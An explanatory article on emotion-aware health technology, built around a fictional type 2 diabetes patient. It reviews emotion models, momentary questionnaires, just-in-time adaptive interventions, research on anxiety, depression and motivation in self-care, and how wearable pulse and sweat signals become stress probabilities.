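# Emotion-aware health technology: sensing anxiety and motivation to support patients' self-care

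## What is emotion-aware health technology?

Emotion-aware health technology is software that estimates how a patient feels and adjusts its support to fit. The estimate can come from heart rate, sweat, the face, the voice, typed words or the way someone uses a phone, and it often comes from asking the patient directly. The support may be a text message, a breathing exercise, easier physiotherapy movements or an alert to a nurse. Much of the interest is in long-term illness, where patients manage most of their daily treatment themselves at home.

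### One patient, one day

Type 2 diabetes, in which blood sugar (glucose) runs too high, requires a lot of self-care: tablets or insulin injections, diet, exercise, and finger-prick tests to check whether these are helping. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Exploration of Self-Management Behaviors and Influencing Factors*, interviewed 28 hospital patients with the condition in western China. Twenty-seven of them did not regularly test two hours after a meal, a reading that matters for adjusting treatment. One 53-year-old man, diabetic for twenty years, said his morning test had already shown that his control was poor, and he "did not want to know" the later figure.

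Martin, a fictional man like him, has a smartwatch, a glucose meter that sends readings to his phone, and a support programme. The day that follows is also invented, but most of its parts come from real systems.

Martin tests at seven, before breakfast, and the number is high. He worries, his pulse quickens and he sweats a little. His watch records his pulse and sweat, and a detector labels the next few minutes "probably stressed". At ten he gets a text message with a link to a short questionnaire about what he is doing, where he is and how he feels. He taps the option for negative emotions. The software has a set of messages for that answer and picks one at random: "Even when you are feeling down, a walk might help." Perhaps he goes for a walk. His second test is due after lunch, but no reading arrives.

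The questionnaire and the message come from a programme that Hietbrink, Middelweerd and colleagues (2025) built for Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes and describe in *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support*. The programme coaches people on exercise and food, but it uses no sensor and does not cover glucose testing. The "probably stressed" label comes from research on stopping smoking, which Zhang, Dziak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Missing data in microrandomized trials*.

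Worry may explain the missing reading, but other patients whom Peng and colleagues met skipped tests because they felt fine, because the finger-prick hurt or, most often, because they did not understand what the test was for. A soothing message would help almost none of these people. Emotion-aware support only makes sense if feelings cause enough of the missed tests and the software can tell which ones.

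### Feelings, moods, motives

*Affect* is the general word for feeling states, but authors define it differently. Salah and El Ali (2025), in *Affective User Interfaces*, include personality. Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2019), in *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition*, follow the psychologist James Russell and limit it to a raw, very short feeling that is not about anything. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* also follows Russell, but uses the related term "core affect" for both emotions and moods. This middle sense suits patient care best.

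An *emotion* is brief and is about something. Martin's jolt at seven o'clock, for example, is about a number on a meter. A *mood* is weaker, lasts longer and need not be about anything. If Martin is still irritable at six in the evening, having forgotten the number, his irritability is a mood. A message responding to the jolt therefore needs to arrive within a few minutes, while one responding to the mood can arrive at any time that day.

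*State anxiety* is the nervousness, tension and worry that a person feels at a given moment, and the bodily arousal that comes with them. Psychologists distinguish it from trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to be anxious. The usual questionnaire, the 40-item State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, measures the two separately. Martin, for example, could be a generally calm man who feels anxious for five minutes every morning.

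An *anxiety disorder*, by contrast, is intense and excessive fear or worry that is hard to control, interferes with daily life and typically lasts at least several months, according to the World Health Organization's *Anxiety disorders* (2025). About 359 million people had one in 2021. People with a disorder usually avoid whatever makes them anxious, and Martin's skipped test looks a little like that, but neither one skipped test nor a morning of pulse readings is enough to diagnose a disorder.

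*Motivation* is the wish and readiness to act towards a goal, here a self-care task. Emotions influence it, but it is not itself an emotion. Michie, van Stralen and West (2020), in *Motivation*, define it much more widely, as all the brain processes that "energize and direct behaviour", including habit and emotional responding. Under that definition anxiety is partly a component of motivation, which makes it awkward to ask whether one affects the other. The narrower sense keeps the two separate, as patients' cases seem to require. Martin badly wants to avoid going blind but skips the test anyway. Another of Peng's interviewees gave up his tablets after a month because he felt young and thought it was okay to stop. He reported no worry, so calming him would not have helped.

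*Self-care* is what patients do for their own health between appointments. WHO's *Self-care for health and well-being* (2026) defines it as the ability of people, families and communities to stay healthy, prevent disease and cope with illness, with or without a health worker's support. Its examples include devices people use to monitor their own diabetes.

### Two ways to label a feeling

Software needs labels, and psychology offers two main kinds.

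The older kind of emotion model sorts feelings into categories. The psychologist Paul Ekman, with Wallace Friesen, proposed six basic emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise), each with its own facial pattern and all shared across cultures. Robert Plutchik proposed eight, which blend into more complex ones. Categories are easy to explain and to train a classifier on, but they depend on vocabulary. Schmidt and colleagues report the objection that Polish has no exact word for "disgust", which is odd if disgust is a universal basic emotion.

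The alternative describes every feeling by its position on two axes. In Russell's *circumplex model*, these are *valence*, from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal*, from calm or drained to highly activated. To find the axes, researchers estimated how far apart pairs of emotion words are in meaning, used a statistical technique called multidimensional scaling to plot the words in two dimensions, and then interpreted the resulting axes. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is low. Happiness and relaxation are both pleasant, with happiness higher in arousal. Some versions add a third axis, dominance, for how much in control a person feels.

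Engineers like the map because they can divide each axis into low, medium and high and train a detector on those categories. Patients can use it to report how they feel by picking from a row of simple cartoon figures or marking a nine-by-nine grid. But the map puts different feelings close together, such as anger and anxiety, which fall in the same quarter. Salah and El Ali point out that "depressed" and "bored" sit very close to each other even on the three-axis version, though depressed and bored patients need different help.

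Stress is harder to classify. Strictly speaking, it is a bodily response to a demand, not an emotion, and researchers usually classify it as unpleasant and high in arousal. But a demand that a person feels able to meet also raises arousal and can be motivating. In 2019, Schmidt and colleagues described distinguishing these two responses with wearables as "a largely unsolved problem". Researchers also disagree about whether bodily signals can represent feelings at all.

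Hietbrink's questionnaire is the coarsest, recording only valence, or whether a patient feels positive, negative or neutral. "Negative" covers sad, angry, stressed, ashamed and anxious, so Martin, frightened by a number, gets messages from the same set as someone who has just quarrelled with his brother. Neither kind of label includes motivation. The Dutch team measured that before the two weeks began, using a survey that placed each patient in a phase of behaviour change, such as starting a new habit or maintaining one.

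### Asking, sensing and deciding when to help

Martin's programme gets its information in two ways. The ten o'clock questionnaire is an example of *ecological momentary assessment* (EMA), which repeatedly asks people short questions in their ordinary surroundings about what they are feeling or doing right then. This avoids relying on memory, since people report feelings less accurately as time passes. The watch does *passive sensing*, which means collecting data from a phone or wearable without asking the person anything. EMA requires effort from the patient and records only single moments, while passive sensing runs for hours with almost no effort. However, turning pulse and movement into a statement about feelings takes several steps of signal processing.

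The next step follows a design called the *just-in-time adaptive intervention* (JITAI), a digital programme that uses data about a person's current state to choose, from moment to moment, whether and how to offer support. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, the paper that set out the framework, gives the aim as the right type and amount of support at the right time. The table shows the six parts of a JITAI in Hietbrink's diabetes programme and in Mobile Assistance for Regulating Smoking (MARS), the smoking study that Zhang and colleagues use as their example.

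| Part | Meaning | Diabetes programme | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant outcome | The long-term goal | More physical activity; a diet closer to national guidelines | Seven days running without smoking by week 12 |
| Near outcome | The short-term change that should lead there | Meeting the day's goal for steps, cycling or food | Using a coping strategy within the past hour |
| Tailoring variables | Facts about the person that steer the choice | Activity, location, mood, physical complaints, weather, cravings | Self-reported stress |
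| Decision points | The moments of choice | Once or twice a day, at each questionnaire | Every two hours while awake |
| Options | What the programme can send | 215 text messages, two a day at most | An easy strategy, a more demanding one, or nothing |
| Decision rules | If-then links from variables to options | If "negative emotions", pick a message written for that answer | If stress is high, send a prompt; if not, send nothing |

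A programme that asks patients how they feel twice a day will miss most of what Martin feels, and by ten his fright may have gone. Eight patients, aged 70 on average, used the Dutch programme for two weeks, and their main complaint was similar. They found the questions easy, but thought they gave too much of a snapshot and too little context, so the advice did not always seem meant for them. Some found the messages motivating, while others were less inclined to follow them. A study this small and short can show whether patients will tolerate such a programme, but not whether it improves health, and that was not its aim.

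When a patient does not reply, the Dutch programme sends a general message, and MARS treats the smoker as having reported no negative feelings and no cigarettes to hand. This is worrying because silence may well not be random. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that people under stress are less likely both to follow a prompt and to answer the question afterwards. If so, the programme would look more effective than it is, and would have the least information about the people it most needs to reach. Martin, who avoids bad news, might not open the link.

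It also matters whether the patient can use help at that moment, which researchers call *receptivity*. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* (2025) tested a chatbot for older adults with cognitive decline. The chatbot first checks whether there is a need, then asks whether the person feels able and willing to do something about it later that day. It suggests an activity only if the person says yes.

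Most just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) rely more on what users report than on sensors. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* (2024) reviewed 62 JITAIs for health behaviour and found that 55% adapted their support using self-report alone, while 13 used passive data alone. Guan and co-authors (2026) reviewed 61 programmes for adolescents and young adults and also found that most relied on self-report.

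### From a "ludicrous" idea to a watch feature

The field began with *Affective computing* (Picard, 1995), a technical report in which Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) coined the name for computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". She already listed human health among the uses and expected wearable computers to supply the data. In her 1997 book, also called *Affective Computing*, she argued more broadly that computers need some ability to deal with emotion to work intelligently and sensitively with people. Some colleagues were skeptical, and Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, recalled that the idea used to seem "ludicrous".

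*Emotionally adaptive support* (Schlicher, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides what followed into three stages. Until about 2010 researchers worked mostly in laboratories with healthy volunteers, using photographs of faces, recordings of speech and the text of film reviews. MIT's Kismet, a robot that combined facial movements with tone of voice, was built in this period. Between 2011 and 2017 the equipment became usable outside the laboratory. The Empatica E4, a wristband, could continuously record pulse and electrodermal activity (changes in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating), and software from the company Affectiva could analyse facial expressions on a phone. Since 2018 deep neural networks have taken over emotion recognition, followed by large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Martin's programme has a separate detector, rule and stock of messages,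 each of which can be inspected, whereas a language model takes in a worried sentence and writes the reply in one step.

Publications on affective computing and mental health were sparse before 2010 and grew exponentially after 2018, but fewer studies involve patients. *Development and application of emotion recognition technology* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a decade of research and includes 44 studies of people with mental or physical illness. Of these, 27 were about hospital use and 11 about outpatients or the home. Fifteen of the 44 relied on questionnaires, often inside an app.

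The products now come in several kinds. Many smartwatches show a stress score calculated largely from the pulse. Mood apps ask users to log how they feel and then chart the entries; people with depression and bipolar disorder have used one called True Colours. Chatbots respond to what the user types, and Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, adjusted its replies to the user's emotional state. Companion robots use cameras and microphones to respond to their users. Rehabilitation systems, such as those used after a stroke, can make an exercise easier or harder when the patient shows signs of frustration or fatigue. These products differ so much in what they measure that evidence about one kind is of little use in judging another. For example, a watch's errors in measuring stress don't discredit a mood app, which relies on what users report.

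### Three claims

Emotion-aware health technologies all depend on three claims. The first is that feelings affect self-care. Martin, for example, skips the test because he is worried, and would be more likely to take it if he were less worried. The second is that machines can detect those feelings, so Martin's watch must flag his fright at seven but not the stairs he climbs at eight. The third is that acting on what the machine detects helps the patient. A message about a walk should get Martin to test, or at least do him some good, without adding to his worry.

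Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A perfect stress detector is useless to a patient who skips tests because they hurt. Even if a programme correctly detects that worry caused a missed test, its message could irritate the patient into switching it off. A programme that asks Martin how he feels does not depend on the claim about machines, provided he answers, and does so honestly. To be worth using instead of a two-tap question, a wristband would have to detect feelings that patients miss or will not report.

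## Do anxiety and motivation affect how well patients care for themselves?

Martin skips his afternoon test because the morning one frightened him. On average, though, anxious patients follow their treatment only slightly less well than calm ones, and the difference is unreliable. Depression makes a much bigger difference.

### What the averages show

The usual reference is a meta-analysis from 2000, *Depression is a risk factor for noncompliance with medical treatment* (DiMatteo, Lepper and Croghan). It pooled 12 articles on depression and 13 on anxiety, all covering patients whose doctors had recommended treatment for a physical illness. Depressed patients had three times the odds of not following the treatment (odds ratio 3.03, 95% confidence interval 1.96 to 4.89). The results for anxiety varied between studies, and the average effect was small and not statistically significant.

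If a quarter of patients without depression neglect their treatment, tripled odds mean that about half of depressed patients do, which is double the risk rather than triple. Later work suggests a smaller gap. RAND's *Depression Associated with Lower Medication Adherence Among Patients with Chronic Disease* (2011) reports 76% greater odds of non-adherence for depressed patients in the United States, which in the same example would mean that about 37% of them neglect treatment. The gap may be smaller partly because RAND's figure covers only medicines, and taking a pill takes less effort than changing a diet.

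Newer studies of anxiety have conflicting results. In low- and middle-income countries, people taking HIV medicines who report anxiety have about 1.6 times the odds of poor adherence. *Financial Barriers, Mental Health, and Medication Nonadherence Among Individuals With Chronic Pain* found that 15.1% of people with chronic pain who screened positive for anxiety skipped medication, compared with 5.7% of the rest. That study focused on financial barriers, so some patients may have skipped medication to save money. For statins, which lower cholesterol, *Systematic review of the predictors of statin adherence* lists two studies with a link to anxiety and two without, and rates the strength of the evidence at zero.

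Anxiety's effect is hard to isolate partly because anxiety and depression tend to occur together. Rao, Zecchin and colleagues (2019), in *The prevalence and impact of depression and anxiety in cardiac rehabilitation*, analysed 4,784 questionnaires from heart patients starting supervised exercise and education programmes in Sydney. Patients with at least moderate anxiety were less likely to stick with the programme, but they were also far more likely to be depressed. In *Depression As an Independent Predictor of Nonadherence to Cardiac Rehabilitation*, the link between anxiety and dropping out was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for depression and other factors, while the link with depression remained. The same paper cites a Colombian study with the opposite result, so the question isn't settled, but some of anxiety's apparent effect is probably due to depression.

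This is a problem for a system built around a stress detector, because such a device detects high arousal and sadness is low in arousal. If depression harms self-care more than anxiety does, a wristband designed to detect Martin's fright at seven o'clock may miss the patient who feels flat all week and has stopped opening the pill box.

### Worry about what?

An average near zero can mean that anxiety does nothing, or that it makes some patients test more and others test less. There is good reason to suspect the second. According to *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making*, worry directs attention to a threat and prompts people to act on it. But people can also deal with a threat by avoiding information about it.

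The best evidence comes from studies of cancer screening, because researchers have often asked people exactly what they were anxious about. *Anticipatory anxiety and participation in cancer screening* (Goodwin, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 74 studies with 119,990 participants. The table shows how many results linked each kind of anxiety to more or less screening, or to the intention to be screened.

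| What the anxiety is about | More screening | Less screening | No significant link | Depends on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a cancer diagnosis | 33 | 7 | 21 | 3 |
| The screening procedure | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing in particular (general anxiety) | 2 | 2 | 17 | 4 |

The pattern is fairly clear when the rows are read separately: people who fear cancer often get tested, people who fear the colonoscopy avoid it, and a generally anxious temperament has little to do with screening. Combining the rows hides these differences and makes anxiety look like a weak and unreliable encouragement. The counts ignore how large each effect was, and 77% of the studies measured anxiety and screening at the same time, so they cannot show which came first.

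Studies that follow people over time also suggest that worry encourages self-care, but only slightly. Hay, McCaul and Magnan (2006), in *Does worry about breast cancer predict screening behaviors?*, pooled 12 of these studies, covering 3,342 women. Women who worried more at the start were a little more likely to examine their breasts or have a mammogram later. The correlation was 0.12, which means that worry accounted for under 2% of the variation in screening. Average worry was in the lower third of the scale, so the result may not hold for women who are extremely worried.

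Specific and general anxiety also differ in their links to self-care outside cancer. Ehmann, Schütte and colleagues (2025), in *Key Factors of Adherence in Cardiological Follow-Up*, surveyed 1,136 German adults born with heart defects. Those who worried more about their heart reported more frequent check-ups, and those with more depressive symptoms reported fewer. General anxiety symptoms had no significant link to check-up frequency. Patients who believed that treatment helped also reported more frequent check-ups, so worry may lead to action only when people think the action will help.

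Without that belief, worry can lead to avoidance. A patient with diabetes in *Facilitating and Hindering Factors of Health Help-Seeking Behavior* panicked whenever the doctor mentioned an eye check and stayed away, reasoning that "if I don't check it, it won't deteriorate". The man in Peng's study who did not want to know his after-meal reading behaved similarly. Some of the people with severe health anxiety in *Illness anxiety disorder* alternated between seeking care and avoiding it. They went through months of appointments, grew exhausted, avoided doctors for half a year and then started again.

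### When the stakes are higher

Anxiety can prompt heart-attack patients to get help sooner, even when they are faring worse overall. The sooner doctors restore blood flow, the less heart muscle dies. For *Impact of generalized anxiety disorder (GAD) on prehospital delay*, Fang, Spieler and colleagues interviewed 619 heart-attack patients in Munich, 71 of whom scored above the threshold for generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent, unfocused worry. Anxious women reached hospital after a median of 112 minutes, compared with 238 for other women. The gap was smaller for men (150 against 198) and could have been due to chance. Anxious patients were also more likely to have decided for themselves to go to hospital. However, they were far more likely to report stress, exhaustion and poor well-being in the months before the attack. The team measured anxiety after the attack, which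 may have affected the answers.

Over the longer term, anxiety can harm even people who seek help promptly. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that, among about 1,000 people with stable heart disease, those with generalised anxiety disorder had a 74% higher risk of events such as heart attacks, after adjustment for other differences including medication use. Stress hormones are one possible reason.

Fear of movement is more clearly harmful. It can keep people with chronic pain from doing things they value. Psychologists describe a cycle of fear and avoidance in which the patient expects movement to cause injury, rests, loses strength and fitness, and then finds movement harder and more painful. Temitayo Olugbade, a machine learning scientist at University College London, told IEEE EMBS, a society for biomedical engineers, that physiotherapists already adapt their feedback to the feelings they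 perceive during an exercise. Olugbade's team wants wearable sensors to offer similar support at home.

Something similar can happen after a cardiac event, when treatment includes exercise and patients fear a pounding heart. *Health anxiety, mental defeat and fear of illness recurrence and progression* notes that rehabilitation usually starts soon after the event, when health anxiety may be at its highest, and that such anxiety is associated with poorer adherence across several illnesses. In *The will to live, illness representations, hope, and heart failure self-care*, patients who saw their heart failure as more threatening did not reliably do more self-care.

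### Diabetes distress

Martin's problem is called *diabetes distress*, which is the frustration, guilt, fear and exhaustion that come from living with diabetes and managing it every day. It differs from depression and anxiety disorders because it is about the diabetes. *Interventions to reduce diabetes-related distress among adults* cites an estimate that up to 80% of adults with diabetes report at least one problem that could cause it. Danielle Hessler Jones, a diabetes researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), links distress to missed medicines and appointments in UCSF's *Addressing Disparities in Diabetes Distress*, and says it seldom goes away by itself.

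The link between distress and blood sugar runs both ways. Distressed people tend to have higher HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the past two to three months, and high readings can cause distress. Martin's worry, for example, began with a meter reading. A correlation between distress and poor control therefore doesn't show whether calming him would lower his blood sugar, or the reverse.

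### Wanting to and having to

Motivation seems a more obvious target than anxiety, since patients have to carry out self-care themselves, but the kind of motivation may matter more than the amount. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built *self-determination theory* on that idea. The theory distinguishes *autonomous motivation*, which comes from interest in an activity or from seeing it as worthwhile, from *controlled motivation*, which comes from pressure, such as a reward, a scolding or the patient's own guilt. Martin might test after lunch because he wants to keep his sight and go on driving, or because the nurse will be cross if the log has gaps. Either reason could get him to test this week, but the theory predicts that only the first will keep him testing when nobody checks the log.

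According to Deci and Ryan, autonomous motivation grows when people's surroundings meet three psychological needs. *Autonomy* is the sense of acting by one's own choice, which can include taking advice. *Competence* is the sense of being able to do something and get results. *Relatedness* is the sense of connection with people who care. Autonomy in this psychological sense can be measured with a questionnaire and is distinct from autonomy as an ethical value.

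Williams, Freedman and Deci (1998), in *Supporting Autonomy to Motivate Patients With Diabetes for Glucose Control*, followed 128 patients for a year. Patients who felt that their clinicians supported their choices became more autonomously motivated. Those whose autonomous motivation grew came to feel more competent, and those who felt more competent saw their HbA1c fall. Ng, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Determination Theory Applied to Health Contexts*, pooled 184 data sets and found that results across health behaviours broadly fit the theory. Most of this evidence is correlational, and improving glucose may itself make patients feel more competent.

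Experiments give firmer support. Silva, Markland and colleagues (2011), in *Exercise Autonomous Motivation Predicts 3-yr Weight Loss in Women*, randomly assigned 221 women to a one-year weight programme based on self-determination theory or to a comparison group. A year after the programme ended, the women who had taken it were more autonomously motivated to exercise and exercised more. Two years after it ended, they had still lost more weight. Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain*, pooled 73 experimental studies and found that such programmes produced small-to-medium improvements in health behaviour, some of which lasted beyond the programme. Behaviour improved more where autonomous motivation rose more, but changes in controlled motivation were not related to changes in behaviour. The effects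 vary a lot between programmes, but these studies are the best evidence that changing a patient's state of mind changes self-care.

### Does relieving the feeling change the behaviour?

Treating a patient's depression does not automatically improve their self-care, even though depression is the mood problem most strongly correlated with neglected treatment. *Effects of Enhanced Depression Treatment on Diabetes Self-Care* (Lin, Katon and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial of 329 patients with both diabetes and depression, half of whom received better depression care for a year. These patients' diet, exercise, smoking and use of diabetes medicines did not improve compared with the other half.

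Treating diabetes distress looks more promising, perhaps because the treatment is about the diabetes too. *T1-REDEEM* (2018) was a trial with 301 adults who had high distress, high HbA1c and type 1 diabetes, the form in which the body makes little or no insulin. Half attended a programme about their feelings towards diabetes and half attended one about managing it, each with a full-day workshop and four online meetings. Distress fell substantially in both groups, with no significant difference between them. In *Reductions in Management Distress Following a Randomized Distress Intervention* (2021), Hessler, Strycker and Fisher found that, among the same participants, falls in distress about managing diabetes went with better self-care and better glucose. This comparison was not randomised, and some people may have felt less distressed because they had started testing regularly and seen better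 numbers.

A successor trial, *EMBARK* (Hessler, Fisher and colleagues, 2024), tested education, emotional support and a combination of the two in 276 adults with type 1 diabetes. Distress and HbA1c fell in all three groups, and the emotion-focused programme improved both most consistently. Distress fell significantly more in that programme than in the educational one, whereas in *T1-REDEEM* teaching people to manage diabetes relieved distress about as well as talking about the distress did. Neither trial had an untreated group, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway, because people who join a study when things are going badly tend to improve somewhat without treatment.

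Anxiety and self-care can also improve together when a programme does not target anxiety alone. *Effects of a health-seeking behavior education program based on motivational interview techniques* describes a randomised study of older immigrant women with chronic diseases. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The women who took part managed their illness better, sought help more and became less anxious. The study cannot show whether lower anxiety improved their self-management or the reverse. None of these trials treated anxiety by itself and then counted how often patients tested their blood sugar or took their tablets.

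### What a system should aim at

Relieving distress is worthwhile in itself, and *Self-Care Technologies in HCI* (Nunes, Verdezoto and colleagues, 2015), a review of how patients use such technology, counts managing emotions as part of self-care. But a system meant to improve self-care should focus on the tasks patients miss and whatever stops patients from doing them. Anxiety is one of several possible obstacles, and sometimes it prompts patients to do the task.

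Calming an anxious patient can be the wrong short-term goal. Suppose a woman's watch registers a racing pulse and sweating at night, and a programme designed to lower anxiety sends her a breathing exercise. This may help if she is having a panic attack. But if she is having a heart attack, her fear would get her to hospital, and a soothing message could delay her by an hour. Calming can also be the wrong short-term goal for patients who fear movement. Graded exposure, an established treatment, has them perform the movements they dread, starting with the least frightening. Their anxiety usually rises at first, and a programme that suggested rest at each rise would teach them that the movement was dangerous.

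For Martin, the evidence suggests that building competence would help more than calming him down. He needs to know what the after-lunch reading is for and what he can change if it is high, preferably through a plan he has chosen with his nurse. A message explaining this might get him to test even if he stayed as worried as before. To send it, the programme would have to detect that he is worried about the meter. A pulse reading cannot show that, but one more question at ten o'clock might.

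## How does such a system work, from sensor to message?

Software has to do several jobs between Martin's fright at seven and a message on his phone. It records a signal, removes the noise and reduces the rest to a few numbers, which engineers call *features*. A model trained on labelled examples turns the features into a probability that he is stressed. A decision rule then determines whether to send a message, and which one. A mistake at one step carries into all the later ones, and the final message doesn't show that it happened.

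### Light and sweat

The green lights on the back of a smartwatch are part of an optical pulse sensor, which uses a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). Blood absorbs green light, so when a heartbeat pushes a little extra blood through the wrist, slightly less light bounces back to the sensor, and these dips mark the beats. The light also changes when Martin bends his wrist or the strap slips, so the raw signal mixes his pulse with movement.

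Cleaning the signal mostly means discarding parts of it. In *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, Al Ghoul (2026) keeps only the changes that repeat between 0.7 and 3.7 times a second, which corresponds to heart rates of about 40 to 220 beats a minute. This removes slow drift and fast flicker, but not the swing of Martin's arm as he walks, which repeats about once a second and looks a lot like a pulse. Careful systems therefore also use the watch's motion sensor to find and discard the stretches where he moved too much. As a result, they have the least data on the busiest parts of his day.

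An electrodermal activity (EDA) sensor passes a tiny current through the skin between two electrodes. The sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, controls the sweat glands, and sweat conducts electricity, so conductance tends to rise with arousal. Liu and Ning (2026), in *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection*, separate the signal into two layers. The slow layer, usually between 2 and 20 microsiemens (the unit of conductance), drifts with the person and the surroundings. The fast layer consists of bumps that rise over one to three seconds and take another two to ten to fall halfway back. Software splits the layers by their speed, then counts the bumps per minute and measures their height. A knocked electrode also produces a sudden jump, so the cleaning step has to smooth out these jumps or flag the stretch as unusable.

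Much of this work relies on one wristband, the Empatica E4. Liu and Ning catalogued 26 public collections of electrodermal activity recordings made for stress research, and 18 of the 23 released since 2018 include recordings from the E4. It isn't clear how well methods tuned on E4 recordings work with other devices.

### One feature, worked through

A healthy heart at rest does not tick evenly. It speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. Heart rate variability (HRV) is the name for this unevenness, and it tends to shrink under stress, while the pulse quickens. One common measure is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. With *N* intervals between beats, where *x* is the length of each, the formula is:

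$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(x_{i+1}-x_i)^2}$$

Suppose Martin is calm and his watch times five intervals between heartbeats: 800, 810, 790, 830 and 820 milliseconds. His pulse is about 74 beats a minute. The differences between neighbouring intervals are +10, −20, +40 and −10. Their squares are 100, 400, 1,600 and 100, which average 550. The square root of that average is about 23 milliseconds.

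Just after the bad glucose reading, the intervals are 640, 645, 640, 648 and 644. The pulse is about 93, the differences are only 5, −5, 8 and −4, and the RMSSD drops to about 6.

Suppose that in the calm stretch the watch misses one beat because Martin reached for his coffee. The third and fourth intervals merge into one of 1,620 milliseconds, and the RMSSD jumps from 23 to about 657. Software usually limits such errors by discarding any interval that differs too much from its neighbours and by using far more than five intervals. Al Ghoul uses one-minute windows, and some other systems use five-minute ones.

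### Faces, voices, words and phones

Cameras let the system track facial expressions as well. Software finds the face in each video frame, marks points such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows, and estimates which muscles have moved and how far. The standard way to describe these movements is the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. It breaks expressions into small units, such as lowering the brows or pulling up the corners of the lips, and describes a frown as a short list of units with an intensity for each.

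The traditional features of a voice are pitch, energy (roughly, loudness), speaking rate and pauses. Newer systems use *learned representations*, which come from a large neural network trained on many hours of unlabelled speech, for instance by filling in short stretches that have been hidden. To do this well, the network has to encode a lot about how people sound, and the numbers it computes internally then serve as features. These often work better than pitch and energy, but they are hard to interpret individually.

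Older text-analysis programs counted words from a list, such as "worried" or "hopeless". A language model processes the whole sentence, so it can interpret "I'm not worried about the needle, it's the number I can't face". It could use Martin's words to detect that he is worried about the meter.

Phones record behaviour without measuring any bodily signal. *Stress and Emotion Open Access Data* (Ometov, Mezina and colleagues, 2025) lists location, the number and length of calls, screen use, step counts and sleep among the data researchers collect. Typical features would be hours spent at home, the number of different places visited in a week, or how often someone unlocks the screen after midnight. Because these features change slowly, they might show that a patient has been withdrawing for a fortnight, but they would not detect a fright that lasts five minutes.

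### Where the labels come from

A model learns to recognize stress in these numbers from labelled examples, and the simplest way to get them is to put people under stress. In WESAD, the most widely used collection of wearable recordings, 15 people watched video clips, gave a speech, did mental arithmetic, meditated and filled in questionnaires, including the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. Researchers can label everything recorded during the speech and arithmetic as "stress", regardless of how each person reacted. In Al Ghoul's gentler collection, 31 volunteers did a stressful task and then relaxed on a virtual beach, with beach scent in some sessions, and rated their feelings between phases.

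To collect examples of emotion in voices and faces, researchers have often hired actors to say the same sentence angrily, fearfully or sadly. This gives clear labels, but for acted emotions, and patients checking their glucose at home rarely express fear as an actor would. Researchers can also ask observers to rate the emotions they see in recordings, which captures how a feeling looks from outside.

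The labels closest to patients' lives come from ecological momentary assessment (EMA), like Martin's questionnaire at ten. One such dataset, K-EmoPhone, covers 77 people over a week. *AnnoSense* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with collecting labels this way. People tire of the questions, and being asked can itself change the feeling. The setting also affects the answers. For example, a dataset from hospital nurses during the COVID-19 pandemic contains mostly negative emotions. Researchers must also match each answer to the sensor data. If Martin answers at ten that he feels tense, the researcher has to choose which minutes of his pulse that answer describes, and a one-minute window could give a different model from a one-hour window.

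### From numbers to a probability

An RMSSD of 18 milliseconds is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the person. If Martin's mornings usually average 30 and typically vary by about 6 either way, 18 is low for him, though it would be normal for someone who averages 18. Most systems therefore express each feature relative to a personal baseline, by subtracting the person's average and dividing by their usual variation, which gives −2 for Martin.

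*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version for a stress chatbot that draws on smart ring data. Before each conversation, software compares the previous day's data with the average of all earlier days and writes a plain sentence about each change, treating anything under 5% as no change.

Another approach is to adjust the model itself. In one study that Liu and Ning survey, retraining on 40 short recordings from the new user raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The largest gain in their survey, from 85.3% to 94.7%, came from rescaling each person's features. But they fault that study for choosing its features using the test data, so some of the gain is probably not real.

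Baselines can be misleading. If Martin first wears the watch during a month when he is frightened every morning, the system will treat those mornings as normal. A new prescription can also shift the baseline. Beta blockers, which many heart patients take, slow the pulse, and a system with no record of the prescription would misclassify the slower pulse as calm.

The table shows how a simple model, a logistic regression, could combine four features. Each feature is measured in steps above or below Martin's own normal level, and the model multiplies it by a weight learned from the labelled examples. The weights in the table are invented.

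| Feature | Weight | At seven, after the reading | At eight, on the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.8 | +1.5, adds 1.2 | +2.5, adds 2.0 |
| RMSSD | −0.6 | −2, adds 1.2 | −2, adds 1.2 |
| Quick skin responses | 0.5 | +1, adds 0.5 | +1, adds 0.5 |
| Movement | −0.9 | 0, adds nothing | +3, takes off 2.7 |
| Fixed starting value | | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Probability of stress | | 80% | 38% |

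The last row comes from a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−total), which converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. Without the movement row, the stairs would have a total of 2.2, or 90%, which is higher than the fright. But this model will probably miss a fright that happens while Martin is climbing the stairs.

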